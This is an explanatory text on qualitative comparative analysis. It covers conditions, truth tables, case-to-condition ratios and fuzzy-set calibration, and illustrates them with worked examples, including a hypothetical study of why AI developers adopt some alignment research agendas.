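# Qualitative comparative analysis for comparing small sets of research programmes

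## What qualitative comparative analysis does

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for comparing a modest number of cases, such as countries, companies, projects or people, to find out which combinations of features go with a particular result. The American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced it in 1987. Most QCA studies have between ten and fifty cases. That is often too many for a researcher to keep all the comparisons in mind and too few for most statistical techniques, as Rubinson and Ragin (2025) explain in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*. The researcher describes every case using the same short list of features, groups the cases that share a description, and checks whether the cases in each group had the same result.

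Pattyn's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, an introduction for evaluators, uses the example of a company course in leadership skills. After the course, some employees lead their teams differently and others do not. Each employee who took the course is a case. The outcome is what the study tries to explain, in this example an employee's use of the new skills at work. A condition is a feature that an employee has or lacks and that may help explain the outcome, such as freedom to organise one's own work or a supervisor who backed the training. Conditions differ a little from the variables of ordinary statistics. Rubinson and Ragin point out that "age" is a variable, while "elderly" is a condition, which means that researchers have to decide at what age someone counts as elderly. The study also needs both employees who used the skills and employees who did not, so that it can compare them.

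### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if the outcome does not occur without it. HIV infection is necessary for AIDS, so the people with AIDS are a subset of the people with HIV. A condition is sufficient if the outcome always occurs when the condition is present, so the cases with the condition are a subset of the cases with the outcome. HIV infection was also close to sufficient for AIDS until treatment became available. Researchers tolerate some exceptions. A few academics get tenure without a strong publication record, but Rubinson and Ragin still call such a record "almost always necessary", a label they allow when more than nine in ten of the cases with the outcome have the condition.

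*Pathways to Change* (Befani, 2016), a guide to the method for people who evaluate development aid, includes a small real example. Six projects in Africa and India encouraged people to report broken water points electronically. In four of the projects, someone then repaired the water points.

| Project | Enough funds | Clear responsibilities | Spare parts | Repairs made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next Drop, Bangalore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
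| Maji Voice, Nairobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smart Handpumps, Kenya | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maji Matone, Tanzania | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Human Sensor Web, Zanzibar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M4W, Uganda | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four successful projects had spare parts, so on this evidence spare parts are necessary. They are not sufficient, because the Zanzibar project had them and nobody repaired anything. Funds, clear responsibilities and spare parts together are sufficient, because all three projects that had them got their repairs. That combination is not necessary, since Maji Matone succeeded with spare parts alone.

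Many of the things people ordinarily call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) gives the example of a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor was it sufficient, because there would have been no fire with nothing flammable nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient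 for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. Here X is whatever has to accompany A, and Y is all the other ways of getting P.

Befani treats funds as the INUS condition among the water projects. The Zanzibar project had clear responsibilities and spare parts, like the three fully equipped projects, but no money, and it got no repairs. Money therefore made the difference in that setting, while Maji Matone shows that it is not needed everywhere. But the six projects do not establish that money is insufficient by itself. That would require a project that had money, lacked parts or clear responsibilities, and failed. None of the six fits that description, so the table leaves open the possibility that money alone would have been enough.

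Mackie's definition also covers some things that are not causes. In the standard example, factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home. Combined with suitable other conditions, the Manchester hooter counts as an INUS condition for the Londoners' departure, although it is only another effect of its being five o'clock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), Mackie took such cases as a sign that his account was at best incomplete.

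### Three claims about causes

People who use QCA generally accept three claims about how results come about, and the procedure makes little sense without them.

Qualitative comparative analysis assumes that conditions work in combination. Mello (2023), in *Qualitative comparative analysis*, gives the example of a contentious foreign policy that needs both a leader who wants it and an opportunity to get it through. The same condition can help in one setting and hurt in another, depending on which other conditions are present.

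Several different combinations of conditions can also produce the same outcome, which the literature calls "equifinality". Pattyn's training example comes from an actual evaluation of subsidised courses in Flemish firms, with 15 successes and 35 failures among 50 cases. The evaluators tried eight conditions and found that no single one was necessary for success, but that eight separate combinations were sufficient. That number is slightly worrying because it amounts to about one combination for every two successes, so some of the variety may only reflect differences between the individuals who happened to be in the study.

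The remaining claim is that the causes of failure cannot be found by simply reversing the causes of success. A condition can be sufficient for an outcome without being necessary for it. In an example from Ragin's *Introduction to the 2014 Edition* (2014) of his first book on the method, "the developed countries are democratic" is compatible with any number of poor democracies. Likewise, knowing that money, responsibility and parts get a pump mended does not explain why a particular pump stays broken. Analysts therefore run the analysis twice, once for cases with the outcome and once for cases without it, and expect the two answers to differ.

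### Sets, symbols and a finished result

QCA treats each condition and the outcome as a set to which cases can belong. In a crisp set, a case is either in (1) or out (0), as in the table of water projects. In a fuzzy set, a case can belong partly, with a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 separates cases that are more in than out from those that are more out than in. One analysis can use both kinds of set.

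Results come as short formulas. An asterisk means "and", a plus sign means "or", and a tilde (~) in front of a condition means that it is absent. Befani's result for the water projects looks like this:

`funds*responsibilities*parts + ~funds*~responsibilities*parts → repairs`

In words, repairs happened where there was money, clear responsibility and a supply of spare parts, or where there were spare parts but neither money nor clear responsibility. Each combination on the left is a recipe, and the recipes together make up the solution. The second recipe describes a single project, Maji Matone, and does not show that a lack of money and clear responsibility helps get pumps repaired. Befani comments that this project needs a different explanation from the other three. A factor missing from the table probably led to the repairs there.

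Two numbers usually accompany a recipe. Consistency is the degree to which cases with the recipe also have the outcome, and coverage is the share of the outcome that the recipe accounts for. Both run from 0 to 1. Rubinson and Ragin give a fuller example, from interviews with 39 women whom United States authorities had caught crossing the border and sent back to Mexico. The outcome is that a woman intends to cross again. The conditions are "embedded" (she has strong ties to the United States), "experienced" (she has crossed many times), "short" (her last journey was short) and "bandits" (bandits accosted her on the way).

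| Recipe | In plain words | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~educated*~employed*experienced*embedded*~bandits` | Little schooling, no job, many crossings, strong ties, no bandits | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| `~experienced*embedded*~short*~bandits` | Few crossings, strong ties, a longer journey, no bandits | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| `~employed*experienced*embedded*short*bandits` | No job, many crossings, strong ties, a short journey in spite of bandits | 1.00 | 0.07 |
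| `educated*employed*experienced*embedded*short*~bandits` | Schooling and a job, but many crossings, strong ties and an easy journey | 0.87 | 0.10 |

This table and its companion illustrate all three claims about causes. No condition is enough on its own to produce the outcome. Having a job appears in one recipe and not having one appears in two others, so employment does not always have the same effect. Explaining why some women had not decided to cross again took three separate recipes. One of these does not include ties to the United States and describes women with some economic security at home whose last journey had been long and dangerous.

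Strong ties appear in every recipe in the table, but they are not necessary for the outcome, at least by Rubinson and Ragin's own test, where they scored 0.85 against the required 0.9. This is possible because the four recipes together cover only 0.55 of the outcome. Much of the intention to cross again lies outside the table, and some of it belongs to women without strong ties. The third recipe's perfect consistency is based on only two women.

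### Where the method came from

Ragin trained as a quantitative sociologist and became frustrated with the training. Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* was an early influence. It compares the combinations of circumstances that led a few countries to different political systems. Moore's argument did not translate into a list of variables with an effect for each, but Ragin still tried to analyse combinations statistically. In a study of the Romanian peasant revolt of 1907, he and Daniel Chirot used interaction terms, the standard statistical way to represent two factors that matter jointly. The revolt was fiercest where peasant traditions and new market forces met, and interaction terms could capture this combination of two factors.

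It did not work with more factors. The interaction terms overlapped heavily with their component variables, the results depended partly on the units of measurement, and researchers could often choose which interaction to report. After about five years Ragin gave up and went back to books he had read as a teenager on Boolean algebra (the algebra of true and false) and the design of switching circuits. *The Comparative Method* (1987) covered only crisp sets. *Fuzzy-Set Social Science* (2000) added partial membership, and *Redesigning Social Inquiry* (2008) developed the approach further.

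In 2014 Ragin reported more than 750 published QCA studies. Rubinson and Ragin report that the COMPASSS research network's bibliography listed almost 2,500 publications by September 2025. The newer figure includes writing about QCA and related methods, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but the literature has clearly grown. QCA began in political science and sociology, and researchers now also use it in business studies, public health, education and policy evaluation.

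### Regression and logic models

The obvious alternative to QCA is regression, which estimates how much the outcome changes, on average, when one variable changes and the others stay the same. Rubinson and Ragin say that anyone who wants the separate effect of each factor should not use QCA.

Befani applies both regression and qualitative comparative analysis to the same twenty young farmers, who faced a fall in demand and could cut prices, launch promotions or cut production costs. Nine of them survived the crisis. An ordinary regression gives the three measures coefficients of about −0.10, −0.01 and 0.17, which implies that none of them matters much. Qualitative comparative analysis examines combinations of measures, and here it shows that the three farmers who took all three failed, as did the two who took none. Befani recommends taking some of the measures but not all.

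It is a good demonstration, with two reservations. First, two of the four combinations that Befani lists as routes to success also contain failures. Three of the seven farmers who only cut costs survived, as did three of the five who cut costs and ran promotions. These two mixed groups contain six of the nine successes, so the example supports a firm conclusion about failure but a much weaker one about success. Second, regression can do better than the first model did. When Befani added a term for taking all three measures at once, its coefficient was strongly negative (−1.33) and statistically significant. The contrast is therefore fairest against regression without interaction terms. However, Ragin found such terms fragile, especially when they join three or more factors, as this one does.

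Evaluators of research more often use a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which a programme should have its effect. In the typical sequence Befani describes, resources lead to activities, activities change somebody's behaviour, and the changed behaviour leads to the desired outcome. For a research programme, this would run from a grant to experiments, then to papers, and then to engineers who do something differently. Drawn as a single chain, the model shows only one route to impact, so it leaves out a programme that skipped the papers and got its method into use by hiring or personal contact. QCA can include both routes, but it doesn't show the order of events, because a recipe lists conditions without showing which came first or how one led to another. The two methods can work together. TASO's *Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA)*, a short guide for evaluators, has the analyst begin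 with a theory of how the programme works and take the conditions from it.

### A dozen alignment agendas

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The field consists of competing research agendas, each with its own idea of what will help. Developers have used the methods of some agendas in training, testing or releasing their models, but not those of others. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) appears suited to explaining why, because the cases are few and unlike one another, no single feature seems likely to explain adoption in every case, and developers probably did not adopt every method for the same reasons.

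The difficulty is the small number of cases. Mello says that QCA can work with as few as 12 or 15, which puts a dozen agendas at the very bottom of the range. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative comparative analysis* cites a 2012 survey in which the median study had 22 cases and 6 conditions. Six yes-or-no conditions make 64 possible combinations, and twelve agendas can cover at most twelve of them. Among the water projects, the lack of one suitable case was enough to leave open whether money alone would have fixed the pumps. With only a dozen agendas, and a person deciding every 1 and 0, it is unclear whether the method can find anything that a careful reader of the twelve histories would not have seen already.

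## Choosing the cases and limiting the conditions

Rubinson and Ragin advise researchers who use QCA to choose the outcome they want to explain before looking for cases, and to include only cases that were candidates for that outcome. The number of conditions a study can include then depends heavily on the number of suitable cases.

Mello chose his cases well in a study of why some democratic leaders pulled their troops out of Iraq before the multinational mission ended. He compared the 51 leaders, from 29 democracies, who were in charge of a deployment there between March 2003 and December 2008. All of them had troops to withdraw. Eighteen announced an early withdrawal, and the other 33 kept their troops there for as long as they were in office. The period was over by the time Mello coded the outcome.

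### Candidates with a known result

A government that never sent soldiers to Iraq could not withdraw them, so including it would not help to explain withdrawals. It would also be misleading, because such governments would be recorded as cases without the outcome, and any feature they shared would look like an obstacle to withdrawal.

The same mistake is easy to make with research programmes. Suppose the outcome is adoption, meaning that a developer uses a programme's method in training, testing or releasing a model. A group that writes only about government regulation has no such method for developers to adopt. If the group employs lawyers and the researcher codes it as a failure, the researcher may wrongly conclude that employing lawyers is a reason why developers ignore a programme.

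The cases should also have enough in common to be comparable, while differing in the conditions under study. *Analysis of factors influencing the organizational capacity of Institutional Review Boards* compares 107 ethics committees in Chinese hospitals. The hospitals all had the same official grade and worked under the same national policies, but the committees differed in age and number of staff. Thomann and Maggetti (2020) point out in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* that the criteria for choosing cases also limit where the results hold. A finding about these committees may therefore not apply to a small clinic.

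Choosing when to measure the outcome is harder for research programmes than for troop withdrawals. If a programme published its first results six months ago and no developer has used its method yet, coding the outcome as 0 would record a failure too early. Young programmes also tend to share other features, such as having few staff, and the analysis may then wrongly identify those features as causes of failure.

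One remedy is to count only adoption within a fixed period, say three years from the first publication, and to leave out programmes younger than that. This reduces the number of cases, which is a problem when there are only a dozen. The length of the period also affects the coding, since a method that a developer took up in its fourth year is coded as a failure under a three-year rule but a success under a five-year rule.

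Conditions also need dates. Mello counted soldiers' deaths only if they came before a leader announced withdrawal. Similarly, a large grant that arrived after adoption cannot explain the adoption and may well result from it.

### Why a study needs failures

Successful programmes are easier to find and better documented than failed ones, so a researcher may be tempted to study only successes. In *Avoiding Common Errors in QCA*, Rubinson, Gerrits and colleagues (2024) list studying only successes among the errors they have met when reviewing others' projects.

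Excluding failed cases distorts consistency, as the six water projects from Befani's guide show. Five of them had clear responsibilities, and three of those five got their repairs, so the consistency of "clear responsibilities" as a sufficient condition is 3/5, or 0.6. If the researcher deletes the two failed projects, all three remaining projects with clear responsibilities got repairs, and the consistency rises to 1. Every other condition and combination also has a consistency of 1, because no failed projects remain to lower it.

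Leaving out the failed projects affects the test for necessary conditions less, because that test uses only cases with the outcome. Spare parts would still come out as necessary. But the failed projects help show whether that finding is trivial. The project in Uganda had no spare parts and got no repairs. If both failed projects had had parts, the condition would have been present in every case, like the oxygen that Rubinson and colleagues describe as necessary for both war and peace.

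Adding a single failure helps little, because with eleven successes and one failure, any combination that the failed case lacks has perfect consistency. Rubinson and colleagues want the table to include whole combinations that do not lead to the outcome. If every observed combination leads to it, they suggest checking the coding or making the outcome more demanding, such as by changing "moderate civic engagement" to "strong civic engagement". A study of adoption could count only methods that a developer used on a released model, not those it only tried out. For researchers who have only successes, Rubinson and colleagues recommend analytic induction, a related method that Ragin described in a 2023 book.

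Including failures does not guarantee a good explanation of failure. Rubinson and colleagues warn that cases without the outcome often differ widely from one another, so the separate analysis of failure may give unclear results. Rubinson and Ragin expect this to be less of a problem in small studies, where researchers pick the cases deliberately.

### Counting the combinations

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible combinations, so *k* conditions give 2^*k* combinations. QCA lists them all in a truth table, where each row shows one combination, the cases that belong to it and their outcomes. Twelve cases can fill at most twelve rows, which is 75% of the table with four conditions, 37.5% with five and about 19% with six.

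These are upper limits, because some cases will share a row. If twelve cases fell at random into sixteen rows, they would fill between eight and nine on average. Real cases tend to cluster more, because features often go together. For example, a well-funded programme usually has more staff. Mello's study of Iraq had five conditions and therefore 32 rows, and the 51 leaders it covered filled 25 of them.

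Limited diversity means that many combinations of conditions have no observed cases. The choice of cases and conditions largely determines how many combinations are unobserved, and analysts later have to decide what, if anything, to assume about them.

A researcher can use a truth table to detect inadequate conditions only when cases share a row. If two programmes have the same combination of conditions and a developer adopted only one of them, the row contains a contradiction. Either the coding is wrong or something outside the table made the difference. If each of the twelve programmes has its own row, no contradiction can occur, and the table would perfectly fit any of the 2^12, or 4,096, possible assignments of success and failure. The researcher could shuffle the outcomes and still obtain a solution with a consistency of 1 that covers all the successes.

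If the twelve cases were instead in six rows of two, only 64 of the 4,096 distributions would be free of contradictions. A table without contradictions would then be some evidence that the conditions matter, because it would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

The same reasoning works when the cases are less neatly arranged. Suppose a fair coin decides every condition and outcome for twelve cases. If the cases fill *d* rows, the first case in each row can have either outcome, but to avoid a contradiction each of the other 12 − *d* cases must match the first case in its row. The chance of this is (1/2)^(12 − *d*). Averaging that chance over all the ways the cases could fall into rows gives the last column of the table.

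| Conditions | Possible combinations | Largest share twelve cases can fill | Chance that random data show no contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 2% |
| 4 | 16 | 75% | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 37.5% | 36% |
| 6 | 64 | 19% | 60% |
| 8 | 256 | 5% | 88% |

With six conditions, twelve cases that follow no pattern will more often than not produce a truth table without contradictions. This is even more likely when most of the cases have the same outcome.

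### Experiments with random data

Critics of crisp-set QCA argued that it always finds an explanation, even in random data. Axel Marx tested this in 2010 by running the method on randomly generated tables. He concluded that it could distinguish real data from random data only if the number of conditions was small enough relative to the number of cases, and that there was also an upper limit on the number of conditions. As Damonte summarises his reasoning in *Limited diversity as overspecification*, complex models tend to give each case its own combination of conditions, so a single case decides whether that combination counts as consistent.

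Marx and Dusa (2011), in *Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (csQCA), Contradictions and Consistency Benchmarks for Model Specification*, used a simulation based on a real study to test whether a badly specified model produces the two warning signs researchers rely on, contradictions and low consistency. Their benchmark tables set limits on the ratio of cases to conditions. Rihoux (2016), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) and Set-Theoretic / Configurational Comparative Methods (STMs/CCMs)*, cites their work in recommending four to six conditions and a maximum of about eight, depending on the number and diversity of the cases. The upper end of that range is clearly too high for a dozen cases.

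A later simulation seems at first to show the opposite. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, generated about 2.5 million random data sets with 10 to 60 cases and one to six conditions. They recorded whether QCA returned any recipe, since every recipe found in random data is spurious. Each additional condition lowered the odds of a spurious recipe by about 13%, and each additional case raised them by about 3%.

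Gibson and Vann also varied the minimum number of cases a row had to contain before the analysis could use it, from one to six. Each increase cut the odds of a spurious recipe by about half, more than any other choice open to the researcher. Extra conditions spread the cases over more rows, so more rows fall below the minimum and the procedure often returns nothing. A second model, in which Gibson and Vann let the factors interact, fits this explanation, because in it the benefit of extra conditions depends on a high minimum. The results are therefore not a reason to use many conditions with few cases, since a dozen cases leave little room for a high minimum. If every usable row must contain two cases, at most six rows are usable, and if it must contain three, at most four.

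### How many cases are enough

Rihoux's rule of thumb is to have at least three times as many cases as conditions, and preferably at least as many cases as there are possible combinations of conditions. Twelve cases allow four conditions under the looser rule but only three under the stricter one, because four conditions give sixteen combinations. *The use of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) to address causality*, a 2021 review of public health studies, gives a more permissive guideline, treating more than six to eight conditions as risky for studies with up to 50 cases. That range of cases is too broad for the guideline to be much use in a study with twelve.

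Sources also differ on how few cases are too few. Mello describes the method as suited to comparisons of 20 to 30 cases, and Rihoux puts the minimum at about ten. Rubinson and Ragin also accept studies with ten cases or fewer. The conclusions of these very small studies depend more on knowledge of the individual cases. Someone who has followed ten projects closely can check whether the money led to the repairs, whatever the table suggests. This is a reasonable defence of small studies, but only if the researchers have that knowledge. Rubinson and colleagues add that having few cases is not in itself a reason to choose QCA over statistics, since the two answer different questions.

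In *A Phantom Menace*, Mkrtchyan and Thiem reject Marx and Dusa's benchmarks altogether. They argue that a purely random process could duplicate any data set that a real causal structure produces, so researchers need not worry about random data when they design a study. They also argue that the benchmarks force QCA into causal fallacies.

The argument about duplicates is correct, but the worry remains. Random data for twelve cases can produce a table without contradictions whether there are three conditions or six, but this happens about one time in forty with three and three times in five with six. A table without contradictions is therefore much weaker evidence against chance when there are six conditions.

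The complaint about forced errors is more serious, because a researcher with too few cases will usually respond to a benchmark by dropping conditions. The water projects show how badly this can go. Six projects and three conditions fail both of Rihoux's rules. If the researcher drops spare parts, two conditions and four combinations remain, and the study passes both rules. The smaller table has no contradictions either, and gives this solution:

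`funds*responsibilities + ~funds*~responsibilities → repairs`

It fits all six projects but omits the only condition that every successful project shared. A reader would conclude that lacking both money and clear responsibility is enough to get a pump mended. Dropping either of the other two conditions instead would have left the same ratio of cases to conditions but would have produced a contradiction, which would have shown the researcher that something was missing.

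Glaesser (2025), in *Case-to-condition ratios in qualitative comparative analysis*, prefers adding cases to dropping conditions. According to Damonte, Marx had the same preference and recommended dropping conditions only where the definition of the population rules out more cases. In the coin-tossing example with four conditions, going from twelve cases to fifteen reduces the chance of a table without contradictions from 13% to about 4%. Removing a condition would reduce it only slightly more, and adding cases lets the researcher keep all four.

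More cases do not always add diversity, however. Thomann and Maggetti stress that the share of combinations observed is what ultimately matters. Three new programmes that closely resemble existing ones would test the occupied truth table rows for contradictions but would not fill any empty rows.

Glaesser discusses separately studies where more cases could exist and studies where the cases are the whole population. A study that already includes every alignment agenda old enough to judge has no more cases to add. Its empty rows do not result from poor sampling, and its truth table may describe the field completely. But the table is no stronger as an explanation, because twelve agendas in twelve separate rows will fit any pattern of success and failure, even if no thirteenth agenda exists. The researcher can wait for more agendas to mature or divide the existing ones into smaller projects,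 though projects from one agenda often share staff and funders and so are not really separate evidence. Glaesser doubts that any simple benchmark will help, because the right number of cases depends partly on the aims and circumstances of the research.

### Ways to cut the conditions

The easiest conditions to remove are those that never vary. Damonte illustrates this with an invented population of eight cases in which either A or B is enough for the outcome. If a condition C that is present in all eight cases is added, the truth table grows from four rows to eight, and the four new rows are empty. Without assumptions about those rows, the solution changes from `A + B` to `A*C + B*C`, and its consistency does not improve.

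Removing C does not reduce fit, but it restricts the conclusion. If all twelve programmes in a study had access to unreleased models, the results apply only to programmes with such access, and the researcher cannot tell from the study whether access was needed. Rubinson and colleagues mention another possibility, that the researcher has set the threshold for the condition in the wrong place. For example, probably every programme has published a paper, while fewer have published a method with working code.

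Related conditions can sometimes be merged. In Rubinson and Ragin's study of women sent back to Mexico, schooling and employment seemed to play the same role in the results, so they suggest merging the two into one condition, which would halve the number of combinations from 64 to 32. Damonte reports that Berg-Schlosser and De Meur similarly proposed "superconditions", which join factors that regularly occur together. She notes that if there are still too many conditions for the number of cases, merging may reduce the problem without solving it.

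Merging two features causes problems when a case has only one of them. Funds and clear responsibilities go together in four of the six water projects, but to merge them into "well organised", the researcher has to decide whether a project needs both or only one. If it needs both, Maji Matone and the Zanzibar project end up in the same row, one with repairs and one without. If one is enough, the Zanzibar project shares a row with the three fully equipped projects but has a different outcome. Under either definition, the researcher can no longer see that the Zanzibar project lacked money.

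Another approach, which Damonte attributes to Schneider and Wagemann, separates remote conditions from immediate ones. Remote conditions are background circumstances, such as the state of a research field when a programme began. Immediate conditions are close to the outcome, such as a researcher moving to a developer's staff. The analyst first analyses the remote conditions alone to find the combinations that matter, then analyses the immediate conditions together with each of those combinations in turn. With three conditions of each kind, the first analysis has 8 possible combinations and each later one has 16, compared with 64 if all six conditions were analysed together.

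Sorting the conditions into background and immediate ones is the weak point. Damonte observes that this is mainly left to the researcher's discretion, and that the measures of necessity and sufficiency cannot settle it. A background condition that matters only alongside a particular immediate one may also be missed in the first analysis and so left out of the second.

Researchers can also keep a condition constant by choosing more similar cases, or start from a theory that needs only a few conditions, as Thomann and Maggetti mention. Choosing more similar cases limits how widely the conclusion applies and usually leaves fewer cases to compare, so it suits a field with many programmes better than one with a dozen. Relying on theory requires earlier research good enough to justify leaving other conditions out.

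Researchers sometimes leave out a condition because too many cases lack data on it. Rubinson and Ragin wanted to include income, but many of the women had not given a clear answer. Missing information had already reduced the data from 49 women to 39, and including income would have removed seven more. They left income out because they judged that the extra precision was not worth the lost diversity.

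Rubinson and Ragin's study also gives a rough idea of what a smaller model leaves unexplained. They began with four conditions, covering schooling, employment, ties to the United States and experience of crossing. These produced a single recipe with a consistency of 0.99 but a coverage of only 0.27, and just six of the 39 women clearly belonged to it. Adding two conditions about the difficulty of the last journey produced four recipes but also quadrupled the number of possible combinations.

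## Turning evidence into set membership scores

Once researchers have chosen their cases and conditions, they have to decide how far each case has each condition. Calibration means turning evidence, such as a headcount, into a set membership score by a stated rule. The rule is needed because a headcount of 20 does not by itself show whether a programme is well staffed. Ragin, in *Fuzzy Sets*, compares calibration to the Celsius scale. A thermometer without markings can show that one object is warmer than another, but not whether either is hot. The Celsius scale adds two fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water, which stay the same whatever objects are measured.

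Ragin admits that social scientists mostly lack the knowledge to set such fixed points precisely. Anyone comparing research programmes has the same problem, since nobody has established how many researchers a programme needs.

### From a name to three thresholds

The researcher starts by naming the set with an adjective, such as "well-staffed programme" instead of "staff". The exact wording affects the scores. Ragin calibrates national income per head once for "developed countries" and once for "at least moderately developed countries". Turkey, with an income of $2,980 per head in his data, scores 0.08 in the first set and 0.57 in the second.

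Rutten (2025), in *A Handout for Getting Calibration Right*, divides the rest of the work into two questions: what it means to belong to the set, and how to recognise a member. For example, a household might count as poor if it cannot make ends meet. To find the poor households, a researcher can either check each household's budget or use an income threshold, such as the minimum wage. Checking budgets is more accurate, because a household with £1,700 a month may struggle in London while one with £1,400 manages in Blackpool. It is also much slower, but usually feasible for a dozen research programmes.

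Suppose a researcher defines a well-staffed programme as one that can run several projects at once and survive the loss of a senior person. The researcher then sets three thresholds:

- **Fully out: 5 researchers.** A programme of this size can staff only one project.
- **Dividing line: 15 researchers.** This is enough for three project teams of five.
- **Fully in: 40 researchers.** Most of the work would continue even if a whole team left.

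These numbers and reasons are invented. A real study would have to support its own with evidence, such as records of what programmes of different sizes achieved.

Rutten considers knowledge of the subject the best basis for a threshold, followed by standards others have set for good reasons, such as the minimum wage. Gaps in the data are a weaker basis. If no programme has between 12 and 25 researchers, the gap may reflect a real difference between small and large programmes, or the study may just lack a medium-sized one.

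Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, gives an example of an outside standard. The United States military sorts potential recruits into categories by their percentile on an aptitude test. The top category begins at the 93rd percentile and the next at the 65th, and Ragin uses these as the thresholds for being fully in and fully out of the set of people with high scores. He puts the dividing line roughly halfway between them, at the 80th percentile. This is not a boundary between military categories, and he gives no separate reason for choosing it. The most important of the three thresholds is therefore the researcher's own judgement, even in this well-documented example.

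### Averages, midpoints and opposites

Rubinson and colleagues warn against using an average as a threshold, because having more than average is not the same as having a lot. An average also depends on which cases are in the study. Suppose six programmes have 4, 6, 8, 12, 20 and 40 researchers. The average is 15, so the team of 12 would not count as well staffed. Without the largest programme, the average is 10, and the same team would count. Rubinson and colleagues accept an average only if the name of the condition makes it clear, as in "above-average family size".

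They also advise against giving any case a score of exactly 0.5. Such a case is neither in nor out of the set, so it does not belong to any one row of the truth table and drops out of the analysis. In a study of twelve programmes, losing one case removes a twelfth of the evidence. Rutten avoids this by putting the dividing line at a value that no case can have. Headcounts are whole numbers, so if any programme has exactly 15 researchers, the line should be at 14.5 or 15.5. The analyst then has to decide whether that programme is well staffed.

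The same problem arises when experts rate programmes on a scale and researchers turn the middle rating into 0.5. For a seven-point scale, Rubinson and colleagues suggest that ratings of 1 to 3 might count as fully out of the set, 4 as more out than in, 5 as more in than out, and 6 and 7 as fully in. The right division depends on what the ratings mean, so two seven-point scales in the same study may need different rules.

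Being out of a set is also different from being in the opposite set. Ragin points out that someone with a middle income belongs to neither the high-income set nor the low-income set. In a recipe, `~well-staffed` covers every programme below the dividing line, including one with 14 researchers that has all the people it needs, so the recipe shouldn't be read as a finding about understaffed programmes. To study those, the researcher needs a separate condition with its own thresholds, which doubles the number of possible combinations.

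### A crisp cut, a rubric and a formula

The simplest way to score is a crisp cut. A programme with at least 15 researchers gets 1 and a smaller one gets 0. *Calibration*, a chapter of Adrian Dușa's handbook *QCA with R*, describes this as simple recoding that hardly counts as calibration. The researcher still has to justify the cut.

A rubric is a written scale with a rule for each score. Rubinson and Ragin used one to score how strongly the women in their study were embedded in the United States. A woman scored 1.0 if she regarded the country as her home and had lived there for at least six years. She scored 0.8 if she had lived there for two years, or for less time but had family where she was going. She scored 0.6 if she had only one of these ties, either a shorter stay or family there, and 0 if she had neither. The scale has no score between 0 and 0.6 because Rubinson and Ragin judged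 that any of these ties made a woman more in the set than out.

A rubric for "programme with close ties to a developer" might look like this:

| Score | Evidence from before any adoption |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The programme and a developer's staff completed a research project together |
| 0.67 | A developer gave the programme money or access to unreleased models, but they completed no joint project |
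| 0.33 | The programme's members had only informal contact with a developer's staff, for example at workshops |
| 0 | The researcher found no contact |

The rules for assigning scores matter more than the exact numbers. Rutten gives two sets of scores for the same verbal grades, where "mostly" scores 0.70 in one and 0.75 in the other, and considers both equally plausible. It matters more that access to unreleased models puts a programme above 0.5 while workshops leave it below.

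Ragin's direct method calculates a case's score from its measured value, *x*, and the three thresholds: *u* for fully in, *c* for the dividing line and *l* for fully out.

`z = 3(x − c)/(u − c)` if x is above c

`z = 3(x − c)/(c − l)` if x is below c

`membership = e^z/(1 + e^z)`

The formula divides the case's distance from the dividing line by the distance from that line to the next threshold, then multiplies the result by 3 to get *z*. It then converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1. A case at the upper threshold has *z* = 3 and a score of 0.95, and a case at the lower threshold has *z* = −3 and a score of 0.05. The formula never gives exactly 1 or 0, so Ragin treats scores above 0.95 as full membership and scores below 0.05 as full non-membership.

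For a team of 20 and thresholds of 5, 15 and 40, *z* is 3 × 5/25 = 0.6, which gives a score of 0.65. If the researcher moves the dividing line from 15 to 22, *z* becomes 3 × (−2)/17 = −0.35 and the score falls to 0.41. The team is now out of the set and in a different row of the truth table.

| Researchers | Crisp cut at 15 | Direct method, line at 15 | Direct method, line at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
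| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.65 is the degree to which the team belongs to the set of well-staffed teams, not the probability that it is well staffed. Ragin illustrates the difference by giving the statement "beer is a deadly poison" a truth value of about 0.05. Millions of people drink beer without worrying, but few would drink it if it had a 5% chance of killing them.

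Rubinson and Ragin recommend continuous scores wherever the measurement allows them, because they keep the most information. Rutten is more cautious and would use the formula only for quantities with a true zero and equal steps, such as money or headcounts. He thinks the number of grades should depend on how finely the concept can be divided. For research programmes, the formula suits staff numbers, a rubric suits ties to a developer, and a crisp cut suits a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the programme published its code.

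### What fuzzy scores leave unchanged

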